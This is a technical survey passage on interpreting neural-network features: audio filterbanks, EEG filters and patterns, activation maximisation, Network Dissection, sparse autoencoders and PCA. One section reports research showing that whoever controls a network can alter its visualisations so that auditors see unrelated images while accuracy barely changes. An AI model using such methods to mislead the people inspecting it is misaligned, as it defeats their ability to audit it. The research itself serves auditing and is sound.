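Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, tested whether the mel scale is why LEAF's filters hardly move. They trained LEAF with 40 filters from four different starting banks. The first followed the mel scale and the second the Bark scale, both of which imitate human hearing. The third had evenly spaced filters, and the fourth had random centre frequencies. They trained LEAF to detect speech in noise and, separately, to identify 397 bird species by their calls. Birds use much higher frequencies than people, so the filters should have ended up in different places for the two tasks.

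To measure how far a filter had moved, they treated its bell-shaped frequency response as a probability distribution. With $P$ the response before training, $Q$ the response after it and $M$ their average, the Jensen–Shannon distance is

$$D(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_f P(f)\log_2\frac{P(f)}{M(f)}.$$

It is 0 for identical responses and 1 for responses that do not overlap. The table lists each score first for a fixed bank and then for a trainable one.

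| Starting bank | Mean distance, speech | F1 score, speech | Mean distance, birds | Accuracy, birds, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.07 | 0.841 → 0.862 | 0.43 | 71.6 → 73.4 |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.826 → 0.858 | 0.22 | 71.4 → 71.8 |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.834 → 0.860 | 0.30 | 70.8 → 71.6 |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.802 → 0.807 | 0.51 | 68.1 → 71.5 |

The larger distances exaggerate the movement, because the same shift gives a larger distance when the filter is narrower. Moving a filter by 20 Hz gives a distance of about 0.40 if its bell curve has a standard deviation of 20 Hz, but only 0.04 if it has one of 200 Hz. When Anderson and colleagues plotted the banks before and after training, the overall arrangement had changed substantially only in the random bank for birds, which had moved towards even spacing.

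Every bank for speech stayed close to its starting point, and the random one scored clearly worse than the rest. If the mel filters had stayed in place because they were already right, the other banks should have moved towards them, so Anderson and colleagues suspect that the training procedure gets stuck. *What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?* (2024) also compared trained and untrained filters, on three tasks, and found that only the PCEN layer seemed to learn. The paper suggests that the initial filters may be optimal, which is hard to reconcile with the results for the random bank.

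A third possibility is that the exact filters matter little because the millions of weights in the later layers can adapt to almost any reasonable bank. This would fit the bird task, where the final accuracies differ by less than two points. *Learning neural audio features without supervision* (2022) also reports that random starting filters worked "remarkably well" on AudioSet, though not quite as well as mel ones. However, this explanation does not account for the random bank's poor results on speech.

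How the filters are parametrised may also matter. Zeghidour and colleagues trained another version in which all 401 weights of each filter could change freely. These filters also started as Gabor filters on the mel scale but ended up spiky and widely spread over the frequency range. Training can evidently move filters a long way, although here it seems to have overfitted.

A filter bank that starts on the mel scale and ends near it is not evidence that the network learned how people hear, because the resemblance was there before training. Untrained networks in the orchestral music study also resembled hand-designed features. To support a claim that the scale was learned, the analyst has to start from several different banks and show that they converge on it during training.

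Random filters can also be mistaken for learned detectors of known EEG rhythms. Zanola, Tshimanga and colleagues (2025), in *xEEGNet*, studied ShallowNet, a popular small network for EEG, on recordings from 88 people with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or neither. Its first layer has 40 filters of 25 samples each. After training, their frequency responses looked like weak band-pass and band-stop filters, but the weights had barely changed from their random initial values. At 125 samples per second, a filter of this length has a frequency resolution of 5 Hz, so even a random one has peaks and dips about as wide as the alpha band (8–13 Hz).

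ShallowNet nevertheless had the highest median accuracy of all the variants in the study. Zanola and colleagues infer that its first-layer features are unlikely to be what matters most for the task. The architecture suggests why the filters had no need to change. The second layer adds up the outputs of all 40 filters with a separate weight for each filter $p$ and electrode $c$, and there is no nonlinear step in between. For one unit of the second layer, the filter that the network really applies to electrode $c$ is

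$$e_c[t] = \sum_{p=1}^{40} k_{c,p}\,w_p[t].$$

Forty random filters with 25 weights each can almost certainly produce any filter of that length as a weighted sum. The second layer can therefore build the filters the task requires even if the first layer's filters are random, so an analyst should plot $e_c$ rather than the individual filters $w_p$.

### Filters and patterns

The second layer's weights for the electrodes form a spatial filter, which can be drawn on a picture of the head. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) discusses when such weights can be read as a map of brain activity. One of its examples is a surgeon who needs to know where a brain function originates before deciding where to remove tissue.

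Two sensors are enough to show the problem. Let $s$ be the brain signal of interest and $d$ an unrelated disturbance, and suppose the sensors measure

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The weights $w = (1, -1)$ recover the signal exactly, since $x_1 - x_2 = s$. Sensor 2 contains none of the signal, but its weight is as large in magnitude as sensor 1's because subtracting $x_2$ removes the disturbance from $x_1$.

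Haufe and colleagues' transformation turns the weights into a pattern, which describes how strongly the recovered signal appears in each sensor. For a single output $\hat s = w^{\mathsf T}x$ it is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x\, w}{\mathrm{var}(\hat s)},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the sensors. If $s$ has a variance of 1 and $d$ a variance of 4, then

$$\Sigma_x = \begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix}5-4\\4-4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

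The variance of $\hat s$ is 1, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$, which correctly places the signal in sensor 1 only. The numerator is the covariance of each sensor with the output.

An analyst needs the weights to find out what the decision depends on, and the pattern to find out where the signal is. If sensor 2 comes loose and its reading rises by 1, the output falls by 1, and a decision tree that uses the output may take another branch. The pattern does not show this. Conversely, a third sensor that measures $s$ plus some noise of its own would have a pattern value of 1 even if the model gave it a weight of zero. The pattern is a set of covariances, so it can mislead in the same ways as other correlations.

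The distinction also applies to frequencies. The spectrum of a temporal filter's pattern is its frequency response multiplied by the power spectrum of the signal. EEG signals are much stronger at low frequencies. If their power at 10 Hz is 16 times that at 40 Hz, and a filter amplifies 40 Hz four times as much as 10 Hz, then the filter's frequency response peaks at 40 Hz, but its pattern is four times as large at 10 Hz as at 40 Hz.

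*Interpretable MEG Decoding of Perceived Speech* (2026), a study of magnetic recordings of brain activity, plots the spectrum of the pattern for this purpose. It criticises earlier interpretations of compact networks for overlooking that the spatial and temporal filters adapt to each other during training. A spatial filter only has to cancel the disturbances that the temporal filter lets through, so $\Sigma_x$ should be computed from the temporally filtered signals.

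### Band power in EEG networks

Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced ShallowNet and deeper networks in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization*. The later filters of the deeper networks can't be plotted in this way, so the team instead tested whether a deep network had learned band power, a feature that EEG researchers already use. Band power is the strength of the signal within a range of frequencies. For example, moving a hand lowers alpha power over the opposite side of the brain.

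The networks had to distinguish movements of the left hand, the right hand and the feet from one another and from rest. One dataset, recorded for the study, came from 20 people, with about 1,000 trials of four seconds each. The other was a public collection of imagined movements. Across both, the deep network classified 84.0% of trials correctly, compared with 82.1% for a standard method built to compute band power.

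For the first test, they filtered each electrode's signal to one frequency band and computed its average power over a unit's receptive field. They correlated this power with the unit's output, averaged the absolute correlations over all units in a layer, and subtracted the result for an untrained network. The difference grew with depth. In the deepest layers, its distribution over the scalp closely resembled a map of the correlations between band power and the movements.

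This resemblance would arise even if the network never used band power, because any unit that encodes the movement will correlate with band power. The correlation between the units and the class labels rose almost steadily with depth. Comparison with the untrained network can't rule out this explanation, because the untrained units have not learned the classes.

Schirrmeister and colleagues therefore also changed the input. They split each trial into its frequencies, added random noise to the amplitudes, left the phases unchanged and converted the result back into a signal. They did this 400 times and correlated the change in each amplitude with the change in the network's score for each class. The altered signals apparently remained realistic enough, since accuracy on them never fell below 99.5% of its original value. The effects were strongest in the alpha (7–13 Hz), beta (13–31 Hz) and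 gamma (71–91 Hz) bands and appeared over the parts of the brain that control the hands and feet.

These experiments are good evidence that the network's output depends on band power, but the resulting maps still describe a filter. More alpha power on the right side of the head raised the score for the right hand, but Schirrmeister and colleagues warn that this does not mean alpha power rises there when people move that hand. The network may be using the right side to subtract noise that both sides share, as the two-sensor model does with $x_2$.

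Because the phases stayed the same, the experiments can't show whether the network also uses the exact timing of the waves. The authors acknowledge that their method only tests known features. They see a hint of unknown ones in the different mistakes that the deep network and the standard method make, but the hint is weak. Only two entries in the tables of mistakes differed significantly between the deep network and the standard method, about as many as chance might produce.

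## Finding out what deeper units respond to

An analyst can add up ShallowNet's first-layer filters and plot the sum, but in most networks a ReLU separates the layers and such a sum gives wrong answers. Take two first-layer filters, (−1, +1) and (+1, −1), and a second-layer unit that adds their responses. The sum of the filters is (0, 0), which would respond to nothing. But if $d$ is the difference between two neighbouring samples, the unit computes

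$$\max(0,d)+\max(0,-d)=|d|,$$

so it detects steps in both directions.

A deep filter's inputs are channels whose meaning is also unknown. Analysts therefore treat a deep unit (a whole channel or a single learned feature) as a function and look for inputs that give it a high value, instead of trying to interpret the weights.

### The strongest inputs in a dataset

The simplest method is to run the encoder on thousands of inputs, sort them by the unit's value and look at the top nine or so, usually with the activation map laid over each. To sort by a channel, the analyst first has to reduce its map to one number. The average favours patterns that fill the image, such as grass, and the maximum favours small objects. If the decision module receives the average, the analyst should sort by the average too. With medical data, it helps to allow only one input per patient, since otherwise all nine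 may come from the same person.

The inputs that activate a unit most strongly usually have more than one thing in common. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of dog eyes, which usually appear together with dog faces, so nine photographs of dogs cannot show whether a unit responds to the eyes or the face.

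### Synthesising an input

Activation maximisation, also known as feature visualisation, avoids the dataset and constructs an input for the unit $z_m$:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,\bigl[z_m(x)-\lambda R(x)\bigr].$$

The search usually starts from random noise and repeatedly changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the objective,

$$x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla_x\bigl[z_m(x)-\lambda R(x)\bigr],$$

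where $\eta$ is the step size. The penalty $R$ might be the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. Many programs also shift or rotate the image slightly at each step, so that only patterns that survive such changes can grow.

For a linear unit with weights $w$, activation maximisation with the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$ gives $x^*=w/\lambda$, a scaled copy of the filter that an analyst would plot in the first layer. The same method can be applied to deeper layers, but the penalty has much more influence on the result there. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that the images look noisy without a penalty. Adding one means that part of what the viewer sees comes from the penalty rather than the unit. Repeating the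 search with several penalties helps to show which parts come from the unit.

### Scoring the overlap with labelled regions

With both methods, a person has to look at the pictures and name what each unit responds to. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, assigns names automatically, but it needs images in which people have labelled every pixel, for example as "sky", "wheel" or "striped".

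The procedure finds a threshold for unit $k$ that its response exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. Let $M_k(x)$ be the region of image $x$ above this threshold, after enlarging the activation map to the size of the image, and $L_c(x)$ the region with label $c$. The score is their intersection over union,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

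The unit takes the name of the label with the highest score, provided that the score exceeds a fixed minimum.

The score depends on the size of the concept as well as on the unit. Suppose "sky" covers 10% of all pixels, and the 0.5% of pixels where a unit responds most strongly all lie within the sky. The IoU is then 0.5/10, or 0.05. A unit that marked pixels at random would score about 0.005. A score of 0.05 can therefore be the best possible for a large concept, though it would be poor for a small one.

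Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, point out that the method can only find concepts in its vocabulary. They also object that it equates matching a label with being understandable to people. A unit could respond to something that anyone would recognise but nobody had labelled. For heartbeats, the vocabulary might consist of the P wave, QRS complex and T wave. The method would then label a unit that measured the slope of the QRS complex as "QRS complex".

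### Can people predict a unit from its images?

Borowski and colleagues tested how much reference images help people predict what activates a channel in Inception V1, an image network also known as GoogLeNet. For one channel at a time, participants saw reference images that activate it strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made by activation maximisation.

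The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without references, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 23 participants chose correctly in 73% of trials with a single strongly activating photograph and 65% with a single synthetic image. Experts did no better than lay people.

The reference photographs had an advantage in this task because the new images were also photographs. If a channel responds to dogs' ears, its top reference photographs and the correct answer will probably all contain dogs, so a participant can match them without noticing the ears. The 92% therefore measures how well people predict responses to ordinary photographs, in which ears and dogs appear together.

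Zimmermann and colleagues separated the two in their 2021 study. Participants chose between two copies of the same photograph, each with a plain square covering a different place. One square reduced the channel's response as much as possible and the other as little as possible. With 50 online participants per condition, accuracy was 60% without references, 67% with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with the other kinds of reference, including photographs. Photographs no longer had an advantage, and no kind of reference improved accuracy by more than about seven points.

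Newer networks have proved no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet in this kind of test. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the original choice task on 767 units from nine networks. These ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had been trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. People shown photographs answered correctly roughly 80% of the time for all nine networks.

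These scores include some successful guessing, according to a control experiment by Colin and colleagues. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was still 60.0% for ResNet-50 (originally 83%) and 53.6% for a vision transformer (originally 80%), apparently because participants ruled out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references. The transformer's original score was about 26 points above its control score, compared with 23 points for ResNet-50. Borowski and colleagues' first experiment also showed weakly activating references, so its scores of 92% and 82% may be inflated in the same way.

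Automatic measures give somewhat different results on network size. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes how clear and how mixed a unit's example images are, and finds that smaller, less accurate convolutional networks usually score lower. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, present a score that can be computed without participants and correlates well with human results. Colin and colleagues note that the differences between networks on this score come mainly from a minority of very unclear units. A network's average score is therefore of little use to someone with a small decision tree, who needs to know whether its four or five features are among those units.

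### What the top of the range hides

The experiments so far tested the strongest and weakest responses. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues also tried harder versions for two networks. The references stayed the same, but the photographs to choose between came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's responses. Even the 99th percentile is an unusually strong response, the 500th strongest in a collection of 50,000 photographs. Yet accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic images. The units that people predicted well in the easy version were not reliably the ones they predicted well in the harder versions.

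The researchers found that the distribution of responses had a single peak with a smooth tail. The strongest responses did not form a separate group with its own cause, which would have been one explanation. People had apparently learned what the extreme cases look like but little about how the unit behaves in other cases.

This gap matters in a decision tree, because the tree compares a feature with a threshold that may be far below the feature's maximum. Suppose a learned feature takes the value 10 for dog faces, 4 for wheels and 0 otherwise. Dog faces appear in 1% of images and wheels in another 10%. The nine strongest inputs all show dogs, so an analyst names the feature "dog". If the tree tests whether the feature is above 3, ten of every eleven images that pass contain a wheel. Network Dissection would probably miss the wheels too, because it discards everything below the top 0.5% of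 responses.

The remedy is to sample inputs from the whole range of values and to look most closely at those just above and below the threshold. In the MsPacman tree by Qian and colleagues, one condition tests whether feature 13 is above 0.81. Frames with values of 0.7 and 0.9 would be more informative about that condition than the frames with the highest values.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove that the extremes alone can never guarantee an understanding of the rest, except for very simple functions. Even a weighted sum of two inputs is too complicated. Consider

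$$u=0.9x_1+0.1x_2,\qquad v=0.1x_1+0.9x_2,$$

with inputs between 0 and 1. Both functions have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so activation maximisation returns the same result for both. At (1, 0), however, $u$ is 0.9 and $v$ is 0.1.

The theorem is about guarantees, and a method without one can still help, as the 82% in Borowski and colleagues' experiment suggests. But a better search algorithm would not solve the problem, because the example already assumes a perfect one.

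### Synthetic images that have nothing to do with normal behaviour

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. Synthetic images look very different from photographs at every stage of the search, so a modified network can recognise them and respond differently. In one example, a unit still responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces a doughnut. Changing the visualisations of a whole layer this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second technique made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing the accuracy.

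This matters to an outside auditor who receives a network from a company with something to hide. Most analysts study networks that nobody has manipulated, so Geirhos and colleagues designed a check for those too. If a synthetic image for the class "cat" shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate roughly the same channels on the way to the last layer as photographs of cats do. They compared the activations in every layer of an unmanipulated Inception V1, using a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

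The similarity was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only after that. The network thus gives the synthetic cat a high "cat" score largely through different processing than it uses for a real one. Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, because a drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph in colour and texture, but the low values continue into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always looking at real examples as well.

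The check covered one visualisation method and units in the last layer, where each unit is trained to detect a known class. For a learned feature without a class, an analyst could compare the synthetic image with the photographs that activate the feature most.

### Units that respond to several unrelated things

Some units, which researchers call polysemantic, have no single meaning. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes filters that respond to both the head and the leg of a cat. Other units respond to things that have even less in common.

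The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a layer stores more features than it has units. Suppose a layer has two units and represents cats as (1, 0), buses as (0, 1) and lemons as (1, 1). The first unit then responds to both cats and lemons. A photograph with a cat and a bus also gives (1, 1), so the network cannot distinguish it from a lemon, but such photographs are rare, so accuracy falls only slightly.

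Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this during training. They add a penalty that pushes each activation map to have a single peak when one particular part of one kind of object is present, and to be inactive otherwise. They acknowledge that this may slightly reduce accuracy. For an encoder that is already trained, researchers instead use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that converts a layer's output into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

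Let $v$ be the responses of all channels at one position. The SAE computes

$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e v+b_e),\qquad \hat v=W_d s+b_d,$$

where $s$ usually has several times as many entries as $v$. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k |s_k|.$$

The first term measures how well the SAE reconstructs the original responses, and the second keeps most entries of $s$ at zero. Each column of $W_d$ has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the second term by shrinking $s$ and lengthening the columns.

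In the example, the SAE could reconstruct a lemon's (1, 1) from a cat feature and a bus feature, each with the value 1, for a total of 2. It could also use a single lemon feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) and the value 1.41. The lemon feature has the smaller penalty, so training favours it. This feature will also activate on the photograph with a cat and a bus, because the layer's output there is identical to its output for a lemon, and no SAE can restore the difference.

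A decision tree that uses the original learned features does not use $s$. If learned feature $m$ is the average of channel $m$ over all positions, then

$$z_m\approx b_{d,m}+\sum_k W_d[m,k]\,\bar s_k,$$

where $\bar s_k$ is the average of sparse feature $k$. A condition on $z_m$ thus becomes a condition on a weighted sum of sparse features, which can still be long. The reconstruction error can also put an input on the wrong side of the threshold.

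### A sparse autoencoder for images of neurons

In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a convolutional encoder. They grew neurons from stem cells of healthy people and patients with inherited Parkinson's disease, stained the nuclei, mitochondria and lysosomes (the cell's recycling compartments), and photographed the cells. They trained the encoder on more than 100,000 images to separate healthy cells from cells with three groups of mutations. A linear classifier on the encoder's output was right 90.3% of the time.

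The encoder's output also contained information it was not trained to capture. The researchers withheld a fourth dye, which marked dead cells, from the encoder. A linear probe could still predict the rate of cell death, with an $R^2$ of up to 0.52 for one of the mutations. A permutation test indicates that this result is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show whether an untrained encoder would have preserved the same information.

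They then trained SAEs of different sizes and with different penalties on a layer with 512 channels:

| Sparse features | Penalty λ | Mean number active | Variance lost, % | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original channels) | – | – | – | 90.31 |
| 8,192 | 800 | 9.8 | 30 | 89.91 |
| 4,096 | 200 | 13.2 | 24 | 89.52 |
| 4,096 | 800 | 7.6 | 40 | 89.52 or 89.88 |
| 4,096 | 3,200 | 2.9 | 72 | 88.23 |

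The paper lists the fourth setting twice, with different accuracies.

To interpret the features, Park and colleagues chose the setting in the last row. In their example images, the original channels respond to mitochondria and lysosomes together, while the sparse features respond to single structures such as the nuclear envelope. The sparse features are easier to name, but they account for only 28% of the variance in the layer. The remaining 72% contributes little to classifying the mutations, since accuracy is only two points lower without it. It may still contain other information that the encoder represents, possibly including part of the information about cell death.

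Park and colleagues also found more mutation-specific features in the SAE than among the encoder's original channels. The SAE had 3,866 active features and the encoder had 512 channels, so a higher count alone would be weak evidence that the SAE's features have clearer meanings. They argue that the SAE makes saliency methods such as Grad-CAM unnecessary, but they still identify its features by looking at activation maps and synthetic images. A sparse feature needs the same tests as any other unit before researchers name it.

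### Changing a feature and redrawing the image

Two sparse features can respond to the same places in the same images and still mean different things. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, give the example of one feature for the presence of a pattern and another for its density. Their method changes the feature and converts the result back into an image. With $w_k$ the feature's column in $W_d$, they replace the encoder's output $h$ at the relevant positions with

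$$h'=h+(\gamma-1)\,s_k\,w_k.$$

The factor $\gamma$ scales the feature, so 0 removes it and 2 doubles it. The method adds only the resulting change to the original output to get $h'$, so the SAE's reconstruction error does not affect the result. A separate decoder network then generates the image that corresponds to $h'$. If the spots on a bird's breast become denser as $\gamma$ grows, the feature probably represents spot density.

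To test these explanations, they gave a language model the evidence about a feature and two new, similar images, and asked which image activates the feature more. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. They tested 1,000 features, with five pairs of images for each. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for features of DINOv3, a vision transformer, on two collections of bird images, one of cars and one of general photographs.

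| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description in words | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Strongest images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Strongest images and redrawn images | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Strongest and weakest images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Redrawn images raised accuracy by one or two points on birds and cars and lowered it on ImageNet. Adding images with low activation raised accuracy by about six points on birds and cars and took almost no extra work. Gu and colleagues regard the redrawn images as complementary, which is consistent with the bird and car gains in the last row. If each figure comes from 5,000 pairs, its margin of error is about 1.3 points, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

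The test also excluded every feature active in more than 0.1% of images and used a language model as the judge, so the results may not apply to common features or to human readers. The decoder is another source of error because it has learned what images usually look like and may add details that normally accompany a pattern, even if the feature does not encode them. A convolutional encoder would need its own decoder.

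People can overestimate how well they understand sparse features. Colin and colleagues used SAEs on six vision transformers and asked participants to click where a feature would respond in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the typical score was 86 for a network trained on labelled photographs, and between 71 and 80 for four more general networks of similar size. When participants described features in words, they were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score. Colin and colleagues also report that a network's performance on other tasks did not predict how understandable its features were, but six networks are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

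### Features that pathologists could name

Specialists can recognise patterns that online participants would miss. In *Deep learning features encode interpretable morphologies within histological images*, Foroughi pour, White and colleagues (2022) took the 2,048 features that InceptionV3 had learned from everyday photographs and studied them on microscope slides from 19 kinds of cancer. They divided each slide into tiles and took the median of each feature over the tiles.

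Feature 983 tended to differ between breast tumours and the normal tissue beside them, and slides with extreme values suggested that it follows how densely the cells are packed. To check this, they counted cells with separate software. The correlation depended heavily on the tissue and on whether the laboratory had frozen it or preserved it in formalin and paraffin:

| Slides | Correlation of feature 983 with cell density |
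|---|---|
| Breast cancer, frozen | 0.69 |
| Breast cancer, preserved in paraffin | 0.24 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma, frozen | 0.28 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma, preserved in paraffin | 0.61 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma, second collection | 0.21 |
| Lung squamous cell carcinoma, second collection | 0.41 |

Cell density thus accounts for 48% of the feature's variance in the first row and about 4% in the fifth. "Cell density" is a fair description for frozen breast tissue, but a tree that used feature 983 on preserved breast tissue would mostly respond to something else. Foroughi pour and colleagues also found 105 other features that correlated strongly with this one in breast cancer.

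Evidence about feature 179 came from genes, cell counts and pathologists. In colon cancer, the feature correlated at 0.65 with the number of immune cells that another program found in the images, but only at 0.2 with earlier estimates of the share of white blood cells. The first correlation may be higher partly because the feature and the cell count come from the same images, so any effects of staining would influence both. Pathologists then confirmed that the feature separates tiles with many immune cells from tiles with few.

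They described feature 1914 in more detail. It is usually higher in lung adenocarcinoma than in squamous cell carcinoma, and in slides with high values they found glands, small finger-like growths and cells with fine bubbles, all typical of adenocarcinoma. Because these patterns occur together in the same disease, the list doesn't show which of them the feature responds to. Editing or covering the glands in a tile that also has bubbly cells, then rerunning the encoder, would begin to separate their effects.

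## Principal component analysis of embeddings

Many learned features vary together, like feature 983 and its close correlates in breast cancer, so naming each one would repeat much of the same work. Principal component analysis (PCA) combines features that vary together into a single axis, so an analyst can start with a few axes instead of thousands of features. PCA chooses the axes by how much the embeddings vary along them, regardless of what the decision module uses.

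### The procedure

Let $z_i$ be the embedding of input $i$, with $p$ learned features, for $n$ inputs.

1. Subtract the mean embedding $\bar z$ from every $z_i$.
2. Compute the covariance matrix $C=\frac1n\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^{\mathsf T}$.
3. Find its eigenvectors, the directions $v_k$ for which $Cv_k=\lambda_k v_k$. Scale them to length 1 and sort them by $\lambda_k$, largest first.
4. Project each embedding onto them to get its scores, $t_{ik}=v_k^{\mathsf T}(z_i-\bar z)$.
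5. Compute the share of variance that each component explains, $\lambda_k/\sum_m\lambda_m$.

The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the scores on component $k$. The first component is the direction with the highest variance, and each later one has the highest variance among all directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. Suppose two learned features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.6. The first component is their sum divided by $\sqrt2$, with a variance of 1.6, which is 80% of the total. The second is their difference divided by $\sqrt2$, with a variance of 0.4. CCA, by contrast, does not weight directions by their variance.

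### Giving a component a name

The analyst can sort the inputs by their score on a component and look at examples from the bottom, middle and top of the range. If the lesions get larger from one end to the other, "size" is a candidate name for the component. The analyst can also plot the inputs by their scores on the first two components and colour each point by a hand-designed feature, such as lesion area. A gradual change of colour along one axis suggests that this component varies with area, and a change along the diagonal suggests that both do.

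The squared correlation between a component's scores and the hand-designed feature is the share of the feature's variance that the component explains. Because scores on different components are uncorrelated, these shares add up to the $R^2$ of a linear regression on all of them. If area correlates with the first three components at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, together they explain 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.09, or 70%, of its variance, but none explains more than 36%, too little to be labelled "area" on its own.

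As with sparse features, a tree's condition on one learned feature tests a mixture of components, because $z_{ij}=\bar z_j+\sum_k v_k[j]\,t_{ik}$. Component names directly help explain the tree only if it takes the scores $t_{ik}$ as input instead of the original features.

### Colouring an image by its patches

So far, each row of the table has been a whole image or recording, and the components describe how inputs differ. An analyst can also apply PCA to the positions within an image. A convolutional layer with 512 channels and 14 by 14 maps gives 196 vectors of 512 numbers per image, one for each position. Each position's scores on the first three components then set the red, green and blue of one square in a picture. Eigen-CAM makes a similar picture from a single direction, without subtracting the mean.

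The best-known PCA pictures of embeddings come from two vision transformers trained without labels. *DINOv2* (2023) describes two rounds of PCA. The first round keeps only patches with a positive score on the first component, which turned out to separate the main object from the background. The second round uses the patches kept from three images of the same category and shows its first three components as colours. Corresponding parts of the objects received the same colour despite differences in pose and style, although the network was not trained to recognise parts.

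Which patches score as positive is arbitrary, because $-v_k$ is an eigenvector whenever $v_k$ is, and the software may return either. *Neural Semantic Surface Maps* (2023) takes the object to be the side that agrees with the network's attention map. With three components, there are eight combinations of signs and six ways to assign the components to the colours. *DINOv3* (2025) reports trying all 48 possibilities and showing the "visually most compelling" picture. This selection can make a difference between patches easier to see, but it cannot create one. Linear probes that label every pixel are better evidence than the picture for the paper's claim that its features are cleaner than those of other networks. On the ADE20K dataset, the overlap between the probe's labels and the correct regions was 55.9% with DINOv3 features and 49.5% with DINOv2 features.

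Colours can be compared between pictures only if the pictures share one PCA. *Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos* (2026) fits the components to all the frames being compared together, and *Oh-A-DINO* (2025) fits them to a batch of images for stability. The first paper also rescales each component separately, using its 1st and 99th percentiles as limits. This makes a component with 2% of the variance look as colourful as one with 40%, as also happens when activation maps are scaled one by one.

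The colours may also follow position instead of content. *Training-free Cross-domain Few-shot Segmentation via Robust Semantic Representation and Matching* (2026) found that position-sensitive channels account for a raised share of the variance in DINOv3, through to its final output. A gradual change from red on the left to green on the right may therefore reflect only position in the image. Flipping the image and running the network again would help to check this, because colours that depend on position would stay where they were instead of moving with the objects.

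### Rendered images with known differences

Photographs differ in many ways at once, which makes the principal components of their embeddings hard to name. Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, avoided this problem by rendering images from 3D models of 1,261 chairs, 701 sofas, 485 cars, 258 beds and 191 toilets. They call the particular model the style. In each experiment they combined every style with every value of one other factor: 36 angles of rotation, 36 positions in the image, 40 sizes, 36 positions of the light or 125 colours.

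Aubry and Russell passed the images through three convolutional networks. AlexNet and VGG were trained to recognise objects, and Places, which has the same architecture as AlexNet, was trained to recognise scenes. They examined the last pooling layer (pool5) and the two fully connected layers after it (fc6 and fc7).

Their method splits each centred embedding $F$ into one part for each factor and a remainder. For style $a$ and viewpoint $b$,

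$$F(a,b)=F_{\text{style}}(a)+F_{\text{view}}(b)+\Delta(a,b),$$

where $F_{\text{style}}(a)$ is the average embedding of model $a$ over all viewpoints and $F_{\text{view}}(b)$ is the average at viewpoint $b$ over all models. The images include every combination, so the three parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the total.

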